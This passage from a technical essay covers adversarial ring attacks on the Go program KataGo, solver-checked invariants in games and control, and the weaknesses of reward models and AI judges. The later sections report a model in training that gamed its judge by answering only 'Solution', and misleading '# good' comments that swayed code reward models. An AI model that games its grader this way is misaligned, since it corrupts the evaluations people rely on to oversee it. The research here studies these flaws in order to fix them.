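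A ring has no dead ends, so, in Wu's words, "messages circulate around a cycle endlessly accumulating more and more liberties". In a ring of 20 stones with 4 liberties in total, the messages from each side have gone all the way round after 20 steps, and every stone has a count of at least 8. After 40 steps, the count is at least 16. If the enemy group inside has 6 liberties, the ring loses the race because it has only 4, but a count of 8 would make it look safe.

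To count correctly, the network would have to track which stones it had already counted, which takes more memory. Programmers make the same mistake when they forget to mark visited points, and their code works on trees but fails on loops. Wu estimates that large rings that aren't already safe for other reasons occur in fewer than 0.1% of games, so self-play would rarely penalise the simpler method. Small rings, such as the stones around a one-point eye, are common and fit within a few layers, so the network can learn them separately. Writing as lightvector in *Ars Technica article about go*, he applies the same idea to eyes, which a network could count repeatedly as it follows a group round.

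The best evidence for this account comes from edited positions. Wu found that breaking the ring usually corrected the evaluation, even when the inner group stayed surrounded. Wang and colleagues compared the network's activations on two positions that differed by a single stone, one with a closed ring and one without. The activations were fairly similar at layer 25, but a few channels differed strongly at layer 26. A version of KataGo trained to resist the attack differed from the original in a similar way on the ring position. A difference this late fits a signal that needs many layers to travel round the ring, but neither comparison shows that these channels count liberties. Wu said he was more than 70% confident that his account was broadly right, but offered it "without explicit evidence or confirmation".

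### Three defences

If rings are too rare in training, adding more of them should help. From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of self-play games from positions with rings, and later raised the share to a few tenths of a per cent. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested this defence and two others. The table gives the main results, with the undefended network for comparison.

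| Defence | Attacker | Defender's visits per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| None | Original ring adversary | 4,096 | 97% |
| Seeded games, until December 2023 | Retrained ring adversary | 4,096 | 65% |
| Seeded games, until December 2023 | "Gift" adversary | 512 | 91% |
| Seeded games, until May 2024 | Retrained ring adversary | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Adversary from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
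| Nine rounds of attack and defence | New ring adversary | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Same new adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Original ring adversary | 512 | 2.5% |
| Vision transformer | Retrained ring adversary | 65,536 | 78% |

After training on seeded games, KataGo no longer lost to the original adversary. Tseng and colleagues then retrained the adversary against the defended network with only 8% of the compute used for the defence. Its win rate rose from 0% to 92% with only a slight variation on the old strategy. Their paper doesn't state the number of visits for the 92% figure, and its table shows lower win rates for ring attacks at 4,096 visits and above. KataGo's developer added positions from the newer attacks to the training data in February 2024, but another retrained adversary, which used a larger, oblong ring, still won more than half its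 games against the May 2024 network.

The "gift" adversary, which doesn't use a ring, sets up a position in which KataGo needlessly lets it capture two stones. KataGo then needs to recapture one stone, but the superko rule forbids this because it would recreate an earlier board position. Because KataGo can't recapture, one of the adversary's dead groups comes back to life.

In each of nine rounds, the researchers first trained KataGo against the latest adversary, then retrained the adversary against the improved KataGo. KataGo played 18% of its training games against the adversary and the rest against itself. With at least 16 visits per move, each new KataGo usually beat the adversary it had trained against and all earlier ones. But the last adversary, which used 26% as much compute as the defended network, still won 42% of its games at 65,536 visits.

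These adversaries all used rings but varied the ring's size and position and the shape of the group inside. These differences barely affect how hard the positions are for a human. Tseng and colleagues conclude that what the network learned from one variation did not carry over smoothly to the next.

A new adversary that had not taken part in the nine rounds, trained with less than 5% of the defender's compute, did well at 512 visits but won only 4% of games at 4,096. The defence made a low-compute attack much less effective against a program that searches, although the last adversary in the series still succeeded.

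For the third defence, the team replaced the convolutional network with a 16-layer vision transformer and trained it on its own self-play games. It won two of three games against professionals, and *Adversarial policies in Go* rates it as "just shy of superhuman" at 32,768 visits. It misjudged rings even on boards as small as 11 by 11, and the retrained adversary beat it in 78% of games at 65,536 visits.

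### A missed structure or a distant capture

KataGo often detects the danger only one move before the capture, which looks like a horizon effect. After Tseng and colleagues published their results, a reader suggested online that the attacks might simply delay the collapse beyond what the network could predict.

Wu replied that this did not fit the gift attack. The sequence takes two or three moves, and the network's raw predictions stayed the same when he changed the superko rule, even though the rule decides the result in these positions. The mistake comes from missing a rule that almost never matters. Because the sequence is short, search corrects this mistake more easily than the ring error.

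For rings, the edited positions also suggest that the length of the fight does not cause the error. Breaking the ring leaves the inner group surrounded and can leave the rest of the fight much the same. If length were the cause, the network should misjudge the edited position too, but it usually judges it correctly. In the simplest races, a correct count of the liberties would also determine the result without any search.

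The distance to the capture still affects whether search can correct the mistake. A ring error is the reverse of a fortress error, because the network rates a group as safe when it can be captured. The opponent therefore has a winning line, which the attacker in a fortress lacks. A search that follows this line far enough reaches the capture, which explains why extra visits reduce the adversary's win rate. The win rate falls slowly because the search uses the same network to choose which lines get more visits, and the network rates the ring as safe until the capture is very close.

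### Network design and training data

The transformer result shows that the ring error can occur without a convolutional network. Even the original KataGo was not purely local, since Wu had added layers that combine information from the whole board. In the Go Magic interview, he says this made the program much stronger. However, a summary of the whole board doesn't necessarily show which stones belong to the same chain, so it may not help with counting round a ring.

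Network design seems to affect how often the error occurs. Ju, Wu and colleagues, in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2025), trained two ten-block networks on the same million human games. One used only convolutional blocks. The other started with one convolutional block, then repeated a sequence of two convolutional blocks and one transformer block. Both then played the original adversary 720 times, starting from 24 positions that already contained a ring. The convolutional network lost to the attack in 70.44% of games and the mixed network in 23.91%.

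The researchers also had each network predict who would own the stones at the end, with +1 for Black and −1 for White, so predicting 0 every time would give a mean squared error of 1. The convolutional network's error was 2.58, which means it was confidently wrong. The mixed network's error was 1.07, so on average it did no better than predicting 0, even though it got some positions right. Ju and colleagues do not report retraining an attack against the mixed network, and retrained attacks defeated all three defences studied by Tseng and colleagues.

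With convolution ruled out as the sole cause, Tseng and colleagues suggest self-play as a likely one. A program that only meets an opponent with its own strengths and habits may never explore certain positions, and can then settle on a way of judging groups that works in all the games it plays. But the convolutional network in Ju and colleagues learned from human games, without self-play, and was also vulnerable. Large rings are also rare in games between strong humans, so a lack of examples would explain both failures better than self-play alone.

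A shortage of examples is also consistent with the quick improvement after the developers added ring positions, but it doesn't explain why networks trained on many rings still fail on new ones. After practising on fortresses, AlphaZero similarly scored well on familiar blockades and poorly on a new type. The counting shortcut could explain this pattern, because a network might correct its count for the rings it has seen without replacing the method that produced the mistake. A transformer could learn the same shortcut, since it can also pass totals between neighbouring stones. The transformer result is therefore evidence against only the part of Wu's account that depends on convolution.

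In the interview with Go Magic, Wu puts more emphasis on the variety of positions. Capturing races differ in the number of liberties, how many the groups share, the size of their eyes, and whether three or four groups are involved. Each combination can also occur with a ring. Humans usually understand the idea after a few examples, while a network seems to need examples of most combinations. Tseng and colleagues propose training against a much larger collection of attacks, or using methods that maintain a population of different players, but they have not tested either proposal on rings.

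### KataGo in 2025 and 2026

Wu told Go Magic that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the ring positions it used to get wrong. He attributed this to the added examples, but said that from a research perspective "the issue is still unsolved" because the network still misjudges some unusual combinations.

KataGo has since changed its network design. According to its training log, version 1.17.0, released on 29 July 2026, was the first to support transformers, which the developers describe as stronger and more efficient than all earlier models. They added the first transformers to the main training run in late August. On 15 September they reported that training was fast and healthy, but that the new networks were probably weaker than they should be because of training problems.

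If the run still includes seeded games, the new networks combine two of the defences that Tseng and colleagues tested separately. The log includes no results on rings or against retrained adversaries. Its strength ratings come from games against other KataGo networks, where nothing in particular encourages luring an opponent into building a ring.

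## Learned invariants that are checked by proof

Extra training examples and new network designs made Go programs harder to beat, but neither showed that a program now judges every ring correctly. That assurance has to come from a separate checker. The learner proposes an invariant, and the checker, which does not rely on the learner, tests whether the proposal is valid. The learner can be wrong most of the time, as long as the checker accepts only valid proposals.

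### Three conditions and a short loop

Programmers use invariants to prove facts about loops. Suppose a loop repeats a command C for as long as a condition B holds. P is what we know before the loop starts, and Q is what we want to prove about the result. King and Koutavas (2026), in *Learning from Mutants*, give three conditions that an invariant I must meet:

1. It is true at the start: P ⇒ I.
2. Every step preserves it: {I ∧ B} C {I}, which means that if I and B hold before C runs, I still holds afterwards.
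3. It excludes the bad outcome: I ∧ ¬B ⇒ Q, so if I holds when the loop stops, Q must be true.

A property that meets the first two is inductive, and the third makes it useful.

*Quokka* (Wei, Sun and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a program that must never finish with x = 700, where the useful invariant is that x leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7. A simple loop of this kind starts with x = 3 and adds 7 an unknown number of times. The starting value has the right remainder. If x = 7k + 3, the next value is 7(k + 1) + 3, which also has it. Since 700 is 7 × 100, with remainder 0, x can never equal 700, and the loop goes from 696 to 703. These three calculations cover every step however long the loop runs, whereas running it for a million steps would test only those steps.

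Two other properties of this loop are true but don't prove the result. The property x > 0 meets the first two conditions but does not exclude 700. The result itself, x ≠ 700, fails the second condition because 693 satisfies it and the next value would be 700. The loop never reaches 693, but a checker testing this property alone cannot rule that value out, so a failed check doesn't show that a property is false.

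The fortress set F defined earlier meets the same kind of conditions, except that preservation requires only one good reply to each attacking move, because the defender can choose which reply to play.

### Working backwards from checkmate

A program can find every drawn position in chess endings with few pieces without any learning. For each player, it works backwards from checkmate (retrograde analysis) to compute the attractor described earlier, the set of positions from which that player can force a win. All remaining positions are draws.

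Captures and promotions lead to endings with different pieces, so the program has to solve those endings first. By 2021, programmers had computed exact tables, called tablebases, for endings with up to seven pieces.

Most tablebases also store a distance, such as the number of moves to checkmate. Without it, a table could mark a group of positions as won only because each leads to another in the group, and the winning side could then move around the group forever without winning. Requiring every winning move to reduce the distance prevents this. The old version of Rybka that scored every won rook ending at 4.92 had no such distance. A proof that a player can avoid losing doesn't need a distance, only a set like F.

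A tablebase records which positions are draws, but not why. It lists the wrong-bishop ending as a draw because the ending belongs to neither player's attractor, and a reader would still have to work out the rule about the corner square.

### Chess positions that one side can never win

A player who runs out of time normally loses, but the game is a draw if the opponent could not give checkmate by any series of legal moves. *A Practical Algorithm for Chess Unwinnability* (Ambrona, 2022) presents an algorithm that either finds a helpmate, a line in which both players cooperate to reach checkmate, or proves that none exists. This condition for a draw is stricter than the condition for a fortress. White cannot win the wrong-bishop ending against good defence, but Black could help White win by moving the king away from the corner.

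The documentation for *chasolver 3.0.0*, the current version of CHA-Solver, includes a position from a real game on Lichess. White has a king on f3, a bishop on f5 and pawns on a6, b5, c4, e4 and g4. Black has a king on f6, a bishop on f8 and pawns on a7, b6, c5, e5 and g5. White ran out of time, and Lichess ruled the game a loss for White.

Each pawn is stuck in front of an enemy pawn. Neither bishop can capture a pawn, because White's bishop moves on light squares while Black's pawns are all on dark ones, and Black's bishop moves on dark squares while White's pawns are all on light ones. The pawns also guard every gap that a king could use to cross. The wall of pawns is therefore permanent, and the program proves that Black can never give checkmate, even with White's help. But if Black's king goes to a8 and Black's bishop to b8, White's bishop can give mate on b7, where the pawn on a6 protects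 it.

According to CHA-Solver, the program has settled every position in which a player ran out of time in more than 7 billion rated Lichess games. In a sample of 10 million games, it took 33 microseconds per position on average and always less than a second. A faster version takes 1.4 microseconds and found every unwinnable position in the sample, though in theory it can miss one.

Ambrona described the original algorithm as complete, meaning that it always reaches an answer. According to the current documentation, however, the full search has resolved every known legal position, but there is no proof that it always will. If it reaches its search limit, it returns no answer.

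*Complexity of Retrograde and Helpmate Chess Problems* (2020) proves that the question is PSPACE-complete on n×n boards, so it is at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with memory that grows polynomially with the input. This is a theoretical reason to expect hard cases on larger boards, but it doesn't rule out a fast program for the ordinary 8×8 board.

### A Go network corrected by its solver

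Ambrona's program needs no learned evaluator, but a Go solver can use a network to choose which moves to try first and a separate exact test to determine when it has proved a result. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go* (Shih, Wu and colleagues, 2025) examines such a solver on problems in which one player must save a group of stones. A line of play counts as a success only when some of the important stones are unconditionally alive, which is the property Benson's algorithm tests.

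Whenever the solver proves a win, it also finds a relevance zone, a region of the board that is enough to guarantee the result. Any position with the same stones inside the zone is also won, whatever lies outside. The solver can store the pattern of stones in the zone as a proven static fact and reuse it. With a table of these patterns, the solver settled 83 of 106 problems within five minutes each, compared with 68 when it used an ordinary table, which recognises only identical whole boards.

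The network's values were sometimes badly wrong. In one problem, Black moves first and can save the group. After one move in the analysis, the network valued the position at 0.99 for White, on a scale from −1 to 1, and it valued the next position at −0.61 for Black. Both values favour White, but the solver proved that Black wins.

The search corrected the error by following lines to positions where the exact test applied, which took 46,557 nodes with the pattern table and 522,342 without it. In another problem, the network valued Black's position at 0.99 after White's winning first move, and search eventually lowered the value to −0.95.

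Both problems involve *ishinoshita* or a similar pattern, in which a player lets the opponent capture some stones and then captures stones in return. Shih and colleagues suggest that these patterns may be too rare in the training data. They looked closely at only seven problems, which a strong amateur chose partly because they were unusual, so these cases do not show how often the network is wrong. The cases do show that the network's mistakes slow the solver but do not make its final result unreliable.

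### Barrier and Lyapunov certificates in control

Engineers want similar guarantees for machines and vehicles, whose states vary continuously and so cannot all be listed in a table. They can use a function of the state as a certificate. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (Abate, 2025) describes several kinds. A Lyapunov function has its lowest value at the desired resting state and decreases along every path nearby, so the system must settle into that state. A ranking function for a program decreases at every step but cannot go below some minimum, so the program must stop.

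A barrier certificate shows that a system never enters an unsafe region. Let f(x, u) be the next state after state x and disturbance u. In the simplest form given by Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour (2026), in *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity*, a barrier certificate is a function 𝓑 with three thresholds γ ≤ δ < η such that:

- 𝓑(x) ≤ γ in every starting state.
- If 𝓑(x) ≤ δ, then 𝓑(f(x, u)) ≤ δ for every possible disturbance u.
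- 𝓑(x) ≥ η in every unsafe state.

The invariant is 𝓑(x) ≤ δ. For example, suppose the next state is 0.5x + u, where u can be anything from −1 to 1. The system starts with x between −1 and 1, and becomes unsafe if x reaches 3 or −3. The function 𝓑(x) = |x| works with γ = 1, δ = 2 and η = 3, because if |x| is at most 2, its next value is at most 1 + 1 = 2. With δ = 1, the check would fail because x = 1 and u = 1 lead to 1.5. The system would still be safe, but the proposed invariant would be too narrow.

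In more complicated systems, a neural network can learn 𝓑. The training loss penalises broken conditions. Leaving out disturbances, a simplified version of the loss that Alavi and colleagues use is

L = Σ max(0, 𝓑(x) − γ)² + Σ max(0, η − 𝓑(x))² + Σ max(0, 𝓑(f(x)) − δ)²

The first sum is over sampled starting states, the second over sampled unsafe states, and the third over sampled states where 𝓑(x) ≤ δ. The loss is zero when the network meets every condition at every sample.

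The network could still break a condition between two samples, so meeting the conditions on the samples is usually not a proof. As *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026) explains, a verifier must then check the whole state space. The verifier is often an SMT solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of logical and arithmetic formulas, in this case a state that breaks a condition. If the solver proves that no such state exists, the certificate is valid. If it finds one, that state becomes a new training example and the network trains again. *Region of Attraction Estimate Learning and Verification for Nonlinear Systems* (2025) uses an SMT solver to check neural Lyapunov functions. In *BarrierBench* (2025), language models propose barrier certificates and revise them in response to counterexamples.

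This loop can become impractical even for small systems. Alavi and colleagues tried one counterexample-guided method on Lotka–Volterra models, which describe interacting populations. The method took 47.5 seconds with two state variables, but with three it had not finished after 12 hours.

Their own method certified a power-grid model with 13,659 state variables in about 13 minutes. It works for monotone systems, in which raising any state variable or input never lowers the next state. The method divides the state space into boxes and trains a 𝓑 that also never decreases when a state variable rises. Within each box, the highest corner therefore gives the largest value of 𝓑 after the next step. Checking the corners covers every state in between, so a loss of zero is a proof.

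The guarantee holds only if the system is monotone, which the method assumes but does not test. The unsafe region must also have a suitable shape, such as all traffic densities above some limit. Another way to handle larger systems, which Abate mentions, is to replace the SMT solver with statistical guarantees based on samples. This avoids a computationally demanding check but gives up certainty.

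### Language models that propose loop invariants

Loop invariants suit language models because a model can write one in a line and existing tools can check it. *Guiding LLM-based Loop Invariant Synthesis via Feedback on Local Reasoning Errors* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a program in which `a` starts at 0 and a counter `j` runs from 1 to `m`. Each pass raises or lowers `a` by 1. The task is to prove that `a` ends between −`m` and `m`.

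ChatGPT-4o proposed that a always lies between −(j − 1) and j − 1, and that j is at least 1. Both facts are true at the start and every pass through the loop preserves them, but they do not prove the result. The loop stops when j is greater than m. If m is 3, these facts allow j = 10 and a = 9 at that point. The missing fact is that j never exceeds m + 1. With it, j must be 4 when the loop stops, so a is between −3 and 3.

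When Li and colleagues told the model only that its proposal was insufficient, it replaced the first fact with the result to be proved. That result is true throughout the loop but not inductive, because it allows a to be 3 with another pass still to come. Their tool, LORIS, instead prompts the model to write out a proof, has a language model translate the steps into logic, and uses an SMT solver to find the faulty step. Here, the faulty step was that j > m implies j = m + 1. When told about this mistake, the model supplied the missing bound.

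On one older benchmark, Code2Inv, models with an SMT solver have already solved every case, according to *Loop Invariant Generation* (2025). Newer benchmarks use different programs and rules:

- LORIS handles C programs with a single loop, and counts a problem as solved when the verifier Frama-C proves the final assertion.
- Wei and colleagues took longer programs from SV-COMP, a yearly competition for verification tools. Their method asks the verifier UAutomizer whether the proposed invariant is true and, at the same time, whether it would be enough to prove the assertion.
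- King and Koutavas removed the invariants from programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier, and kept only programs that cannot be verified without them. They fine-tuned small models partly on correct invariants that they had deliberately broken, paired with the verifier's error messages.

| Benchmark | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, 460 programs | GPT-4.1 | 445 solved in at least one of five runs |
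| Li and colleagues, 50 programs with non-linear properties | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 47 solved |
| Wei and colleagues, 866 programs | GPT-5.2 | 710 invariants verified |
| King and Koutavas, 472 programs | Gemma-4-E4B | 50.8% on the first attempt, up from 8.1% before fine-tuning |
| King and Koutavas, 472 programs | Qwen3.5-4B | 53.6% on the first attempt, up from 9.3% before fine-tuning |

GPT-4.1 solved 305 of the 460 programs at least once without LORIS's feedback, and another 140 only with it. The 710 verified invariants in the SV-COMP benchmark are less impressive than they look, because UAutomizer can also find invariants by itself. With a limit of 60 seconds, GPT-5.2's proposals let UAutomizer solve 21 programs that it could not solve alone, but with 500 seconds the gain was only one program. On a separate set of problems that UAutomizer could not solve in ten minutes, the same method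 solved 24 within 250 seconds.

### Judging whether a program stops

A single benchmark on termination shows the difference between giving a verdict and proving it. In *LLMs versus the Halting Problem*, Sultan, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues (2026) tested language models on all 2,328 termination tasks from SV-COMP 2025. The models had to decide whether each C program stops for every input. For a program that can run forever, they also had to give a witness, which is a graph of program states containing a cycle the program can repeat forever. UAutomizer checked the witnesses.

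The scoring strongly discourages guessing:

| Answer | Points |
|---|---:|
| Correctly says the program always stops | +2 |
| Correctly says it can run for ever, with a valid witness | +1 |
| Correctly says it can run for ever, without a valid witness | 0 |
| "Unknown" | 0 |
| Wrongly says it can run for ever | −16 |
| Wrongly says it always stops | −32 |

To avoid the penalties, the researchers drew ten answers for each program and recorded "unknown" if the answers differed. GPT-5 scored 3,520 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 3,448, behind only the competition's winning tool, PROTON. But only 41.4% of GPT-5's correct verdicts that a program can run forever came with a valid witness. All of GPT-5's witnesses had the right format, so formatting errors did not cause this.

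A correct verdict that a program always stops earned two points, and the models did not have to supply a proof, such as a ranking function. The high scores therefore show good judgement more than an ability to prove termination. These are 2025 models, and newer ones may be better at writing witnesses.

Short programs were much easier. On 40 short programs that can run forever, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave a correct witness 80% of the time. When it only had to write a condition on the inputs, such as "x is negative and y is zero", it was right 87% of the time. Human annotators supplied the correct conditions, and a solver checked whether the model's condition was logically equivalent to theirs.

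### Proposing and scoring

A score is hard to check because it comes without a reason. On the smallest Nim board, a value network was right in about 90% of positions, but nothing in its output showed which positions it got wrong. A program can check the nim-sum rule completely by testing every legal move from each of the board's 3,840 positions. This check works equally well whether the rule came from a mathematician or an unreliable network.

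The learner also has to write the invariant in a form the checker accepts, which is harder than outputting a number. But once the checker has verified the invariant, the result covers every continuation, including ones unlike anything in the training data.

### What checking requires

A checker needs a formal model of the possible steps. Chess rules and programming languages provide one, but a proof about a physical machine is only as reliable as the model of that machine. The checker also needs an exact statement of the goal. In one Go problem, the solver saved the group with a move that the problem book marks as a failure because it secures less territory. The move was correct for the goal the solver had been given, which did not include territory.

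Even with a perfect model, checking can be slow or impossible. No program can decide for every other program whether it stops, and none can find a suitable loop invariant in every case, so practical verifiers have time limits. King and Koutavas count a timeout as a failure and acknowledge that this may reject some invariants that were good enough.

Wei and colleagues examined 50 timeouts by hand. The proposed invariant was wrong in only 7. In 23 it was identical or nearly identical to the original assertion, so it didn't help the verifier. In 5 it was strong and useful, but the verifier still ran out of time. Their method reports such cases as inconclusive. If a learner received the same penalty for all 50, it would learn to avoid some true invariants along with the false ones.

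The main difficulty with ordinary text is producing a correct formal model of it. In LORIS, the language model incorrectly translated 18 of 108 sampled reasoning steps into logic. Such an error can waste a round of feedback, but it cannot make a false invariant pass, because Frama-C checks the final proposed invariant against the program. An essay or a piece of medical advice has no program to check against.

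## How reward models score answers whose meaning has not changed

When no program can check an answer, developers often rely on a reward model's score. The right score is hard to determine, but invariance is easier to test, because two answers to the same request that mean the same thing should get about the same score.

### Learning from pairs of answers

To build a reward model, developers usually start from a language model and change its output from text to a single number, r. The standard way to train it on a judge's comparisons uses the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952 and gives the probability that the judge prefers answer a to answer b as

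P(a over b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ)

If the judge chose a, the loss for the pair is

−log σ(r(a) − r(b))

*reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) includes a request to name two animal species that live in the ocean. The better answer is "Dolphin and shark." The worse one lists sharks, whales and dolphins, which is one too many. If a model at first scores the better answer 0.4 and the worse one 1.2, the difference is −0.8, so the model gives the judge's choice a probability of 31%, and the loss is 1.17. If training moves the scores to 1.5 and 0.1, the probability rises to 80% and the loss falls to 0.22. Adding 10 to both scores would change neither the probability nor the loss, because both depend only on the difference between the scores.

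The loss also falls if the model learns something that merely tends to accompany good answers. Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, cite an analysis of open preference datasets in which the longer answer was the preferred one 56–63% of the time. Take 60%, and suppose a model knows only which answer is longer. If it scores the longer answer w points higher, its average loss is

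−0.6 log σ(w) − 0.4 log σ(−w)

The loss is 0.693 when w, the weight on length, is 0, and reaches its minimum of 0.673 when w is about 0.41. The model has reduced its loss without learning anything about the content. Any other feature that predicts the judge's choice better than chance, such as bold headings or a confident tone, would reduce the loss in the same way. Length would stop helping only if the model already captured everything that made judges prefer one answer to another.

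The loss doesn't require equal scores for equivalent answers. "Shark and dolphin." means the same as the better answer above, but if it appears in no training pair, the loss doesn't include its score. The network may still score the two alike because it uses the same parameters for both. If a judge had to choose between them, the loss would push their scores apart.

### Paraphrases, typos and swapped formats

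Wu and colleagues started from RewardBench, a widely used benchmark in which a model must identify the better of two answers. They changed the requests and answers in 28 ways that should not change which answer is better, and tested ten models from the top of the RewardBench leaderboard in December 2024. The table shows the accuracy of two of these models before and after some of the changes; guessing would give 50%. The 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward model scores each answer separately, while the 70-billion-parameter Skywork-Critic model is given both answers and picks one.

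| Change | Skywork-Reward 8B | Skywork-Critic 70B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ten quotation marks on each side of the text | 91% → 92% | 95% → 95% |
| Typos from neighbouring keys in 30% of words | 91% → 87% | 92% → 90% |
| Paraphrase by a language model | 91% → 75% | 92% → 82% |
| Letters replaced by lookalikes from other alphabets | 90% → 59% | 92% → 59% |
| Maths: the two answers swap formats | 95% → 73% | 97% → 83% |
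| Code: "# bad" after every line of both answers | 93% → 93% | 99% → 99% |
| Code: "# bad" in the better answer, "# good" in the worse | 93% → 22% | 99% → 42% |
| Code: each answer followed by the other one | 93% → 15% | 99% → 49% |

Formatting explains the maths result. In RewardBench, every correct maths solution puts its final result in a box, and every wrong one puts it under an "Answer" heading. A model could pick the right solution from the format alone, and both models became much less accurate when the formats were swapped.

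The comments don't change what the code does. Marking every line of both answers as bad made no difference to either model. When the comments favoured the worse answer, both models usually chose it, so the comments influenced their choices more than the code did. In the last test, the added code comes after a return statement, so it never runs.

Some of the drop for paraphrases may be justified, because some paraphrases may have changed the meaning. A language model wrote them, and Wu and colleagues checked only a small number by hand. This objection doesn't apply to the fixed edits, such as swapping formats. The changes also altered the models' ranking. Among the seven that output scores, the model that was most accurate on the original pairs lost first place after 18 of the 28 changes.

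RM-Bench, another benchmark, measures how much style affects whether reward models favor correct answers. Each answer comes in three versions: short, detailed in plain text, and detailed with headings and other formatting. Wang and colleagues trained a reward model based on Gemma 2 9B, an open language model from Google, and tested it on correct and wrong answers in every combination of styles. It scored the correct answer higher 87.6% of the time when that answer had the more elaborate style, 70.6% when the styles matched, and 42.4% when the wrong answer was more elaborate.

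A model that judged only content would be equally accurate in all three cases. To estimate the effect of style, we assume that the gaps between scores follow a normal distribution with the same spread in each case. Correctness then shifts the average gap by 0.54 standard deviations in favour of the right answer, and making the wrong answer more elaborate shifts it back by 0.73.

Another test is whether equally good answers get similar scores even when their content differs. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) includes requests such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A model does well if it scores every correct colour above every wrong one and the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the right ones. The best model overall, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, scored 81.2 out of 100 on this part of the benchmark, while a smaller model from the same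 series scored 67.4.

Small changes to the input can affect even a reward model with a high benchmark score. *Reward Auditor* (2025) found statistically significant effects on a leading model for all ten types of change to chat inputs, although a significant effect can be small.

*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) searches for rewordings that reverse a reward model's preference between two answers. It finds the words that affect the score most, has GPT-4o replace them with synonyms, and repeats this until the reward model prefers the other answer. The search shows that such rewordings exist, but not how often ordinary rewording would reverse a preference. Another test takes an answer that gives the correct date for the signing of the Declaration of Independence and adds a warning that the answer may be misleading. A lower score is defensible here, because the false warning makes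 the answer worse.

### Rewording the instructions and changing the order

Developers can also use an ordinary language model as a judge by describing the task in a prompt. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) rephrased such prompts and measured how well the resulting verdicts agreed, using kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The versions were nearly identical in meaning by an automatic measure (0.92–0.95), but kappa ranged from 0.0 to 0.7. Verdicts did not agree more when the versions were closer in meaning, and no version was best on every dataset.

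*Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) reports a similar problem in models that judge recordings of robots, where rewording the task could change the verdict on the same recording. Two models trained as reward models were much more stable than general-purpose ones. Increasing model size alone did not solve the problem.

The order of two answers can affect a judge's verdict only if the judge reads them together. *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO* (2026) trains such judges with a reward of +1 if they pick the same answer after the two are swapped and −1 if they don't. A judge that always chose the longer answer would always get +1, so the method also rewards correct verdicts.

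### Empty answers that judges accept

Some phrases add nothing to an answer but can still make a judge accept it. Zhao, Liu and colleagues discovered this when a training run collapsed (*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, 2025). The model in training had started to answer with only a phrase such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", and the judge marked these answers correct.

They then tested ten such responses, including a blank space, a colon and the word for "solution" in several languages. Each judge saw a question, the correct answer and one of these responses, and had to say whether the two matched. None did, so every acceptance was a mistake. The table gives the share of wrong acceptances over five sets of questions, and the highest share for any one response on any one set.

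| Judge | Average | Highest |
|---|---:|---:|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| General-Verifier | 9.7% | 87.0% |
| GPT-o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Multi-sub RM | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| Master-RM 7B | 0.1% | 2.9% |

Ordinary accuracy tests at the time did not reveal the fault in these judges, which date from 2025 or earlier. Qwen2.5 72B agreed well with human graders on normal answers (kappa 0.88). Claude 4 Sonnet was 95% accurate on a standard benchmark for such judges, yet accepted a blank space as a correct answer to 57.7% of the problems in MATH, a set of high-school competition questions.

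Removing the question from the judge's prompt, leaving only the response and the correct answer, almost eliminated the problem in mathematics. For Qwen2.5 72B, the average rate fell from 87.6% to 0% on grade-school problems and from 78.7% to 2.8% on MATH, but only from 62.3% to 50.1% on a set of general reasoning questions. One possible explanation is that the judge could compare the response with the correct answer but, when given the question, mostly ignored the response and checked whether the correct answer fitted the question.

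*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of automatic graders. In one study, researchers searched for new phrases among the outputs a judge was likely to produce, instead of using a fixed list. In 22 of 24 combinations of judge and dataset, they found tokens that the judge accepted more than 90% of the time. Gupta and Joshi treat this as an upper bound because more realistic additions worked less often.

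Programs that compare answers by fixed rules tend to reject correct answers written in a different form. A text matcher, for example, may reject "0.5" when the correct answer is "1/2". In one audit that Gupta and Joshi describe, four configurations of common mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of rewritten answers that were mathematically identical to the correct one. These programs aren't trained on preferences, so training on biased comparisons can't be the only reason graders treat equivalent answers differently.

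### Training on paraphrases

Wu and colleagues tried adding the missing requirement to the loss. They trained on answers with numerical ratings s instead of pairs, and had a language model paraphrase each answer y into ỹ. For each example, the loss was

(r(y) − s)² + α(r(y) − r(ỹ))²

The first term pulls the score towards the rating, and the second pulls the scores of the answer and its paraphrase together. The weight α was 10. The table compares this model with one trained only on the first term. The last column gives the average drop in accuracy from changes other than paraphrasing. Neither model was trained on those changes.

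| Type of request | Training | Original pairs | Changed pairs | Drop from other changes |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Chat | Standard | 93.6% | 78.3% | 15.9 points |
| Chat | With paraphrases | 90.5% | 82.6% | 8.3 points |
| Difficult chat | Standard | 70.6% | 54.1% | 17.1 points |
| Difficult chat | With paraphrases | 66.4% | 57.7% | 8.9 points |
| Safety | Standard | 84.6% | 75.3% | 9.1 points |
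| Safety | With paraphrases | 78.9% | 73.1% | 5.8 points |
| Code and maths | Standard | 86.6% | 65.9% | 21.9 points |
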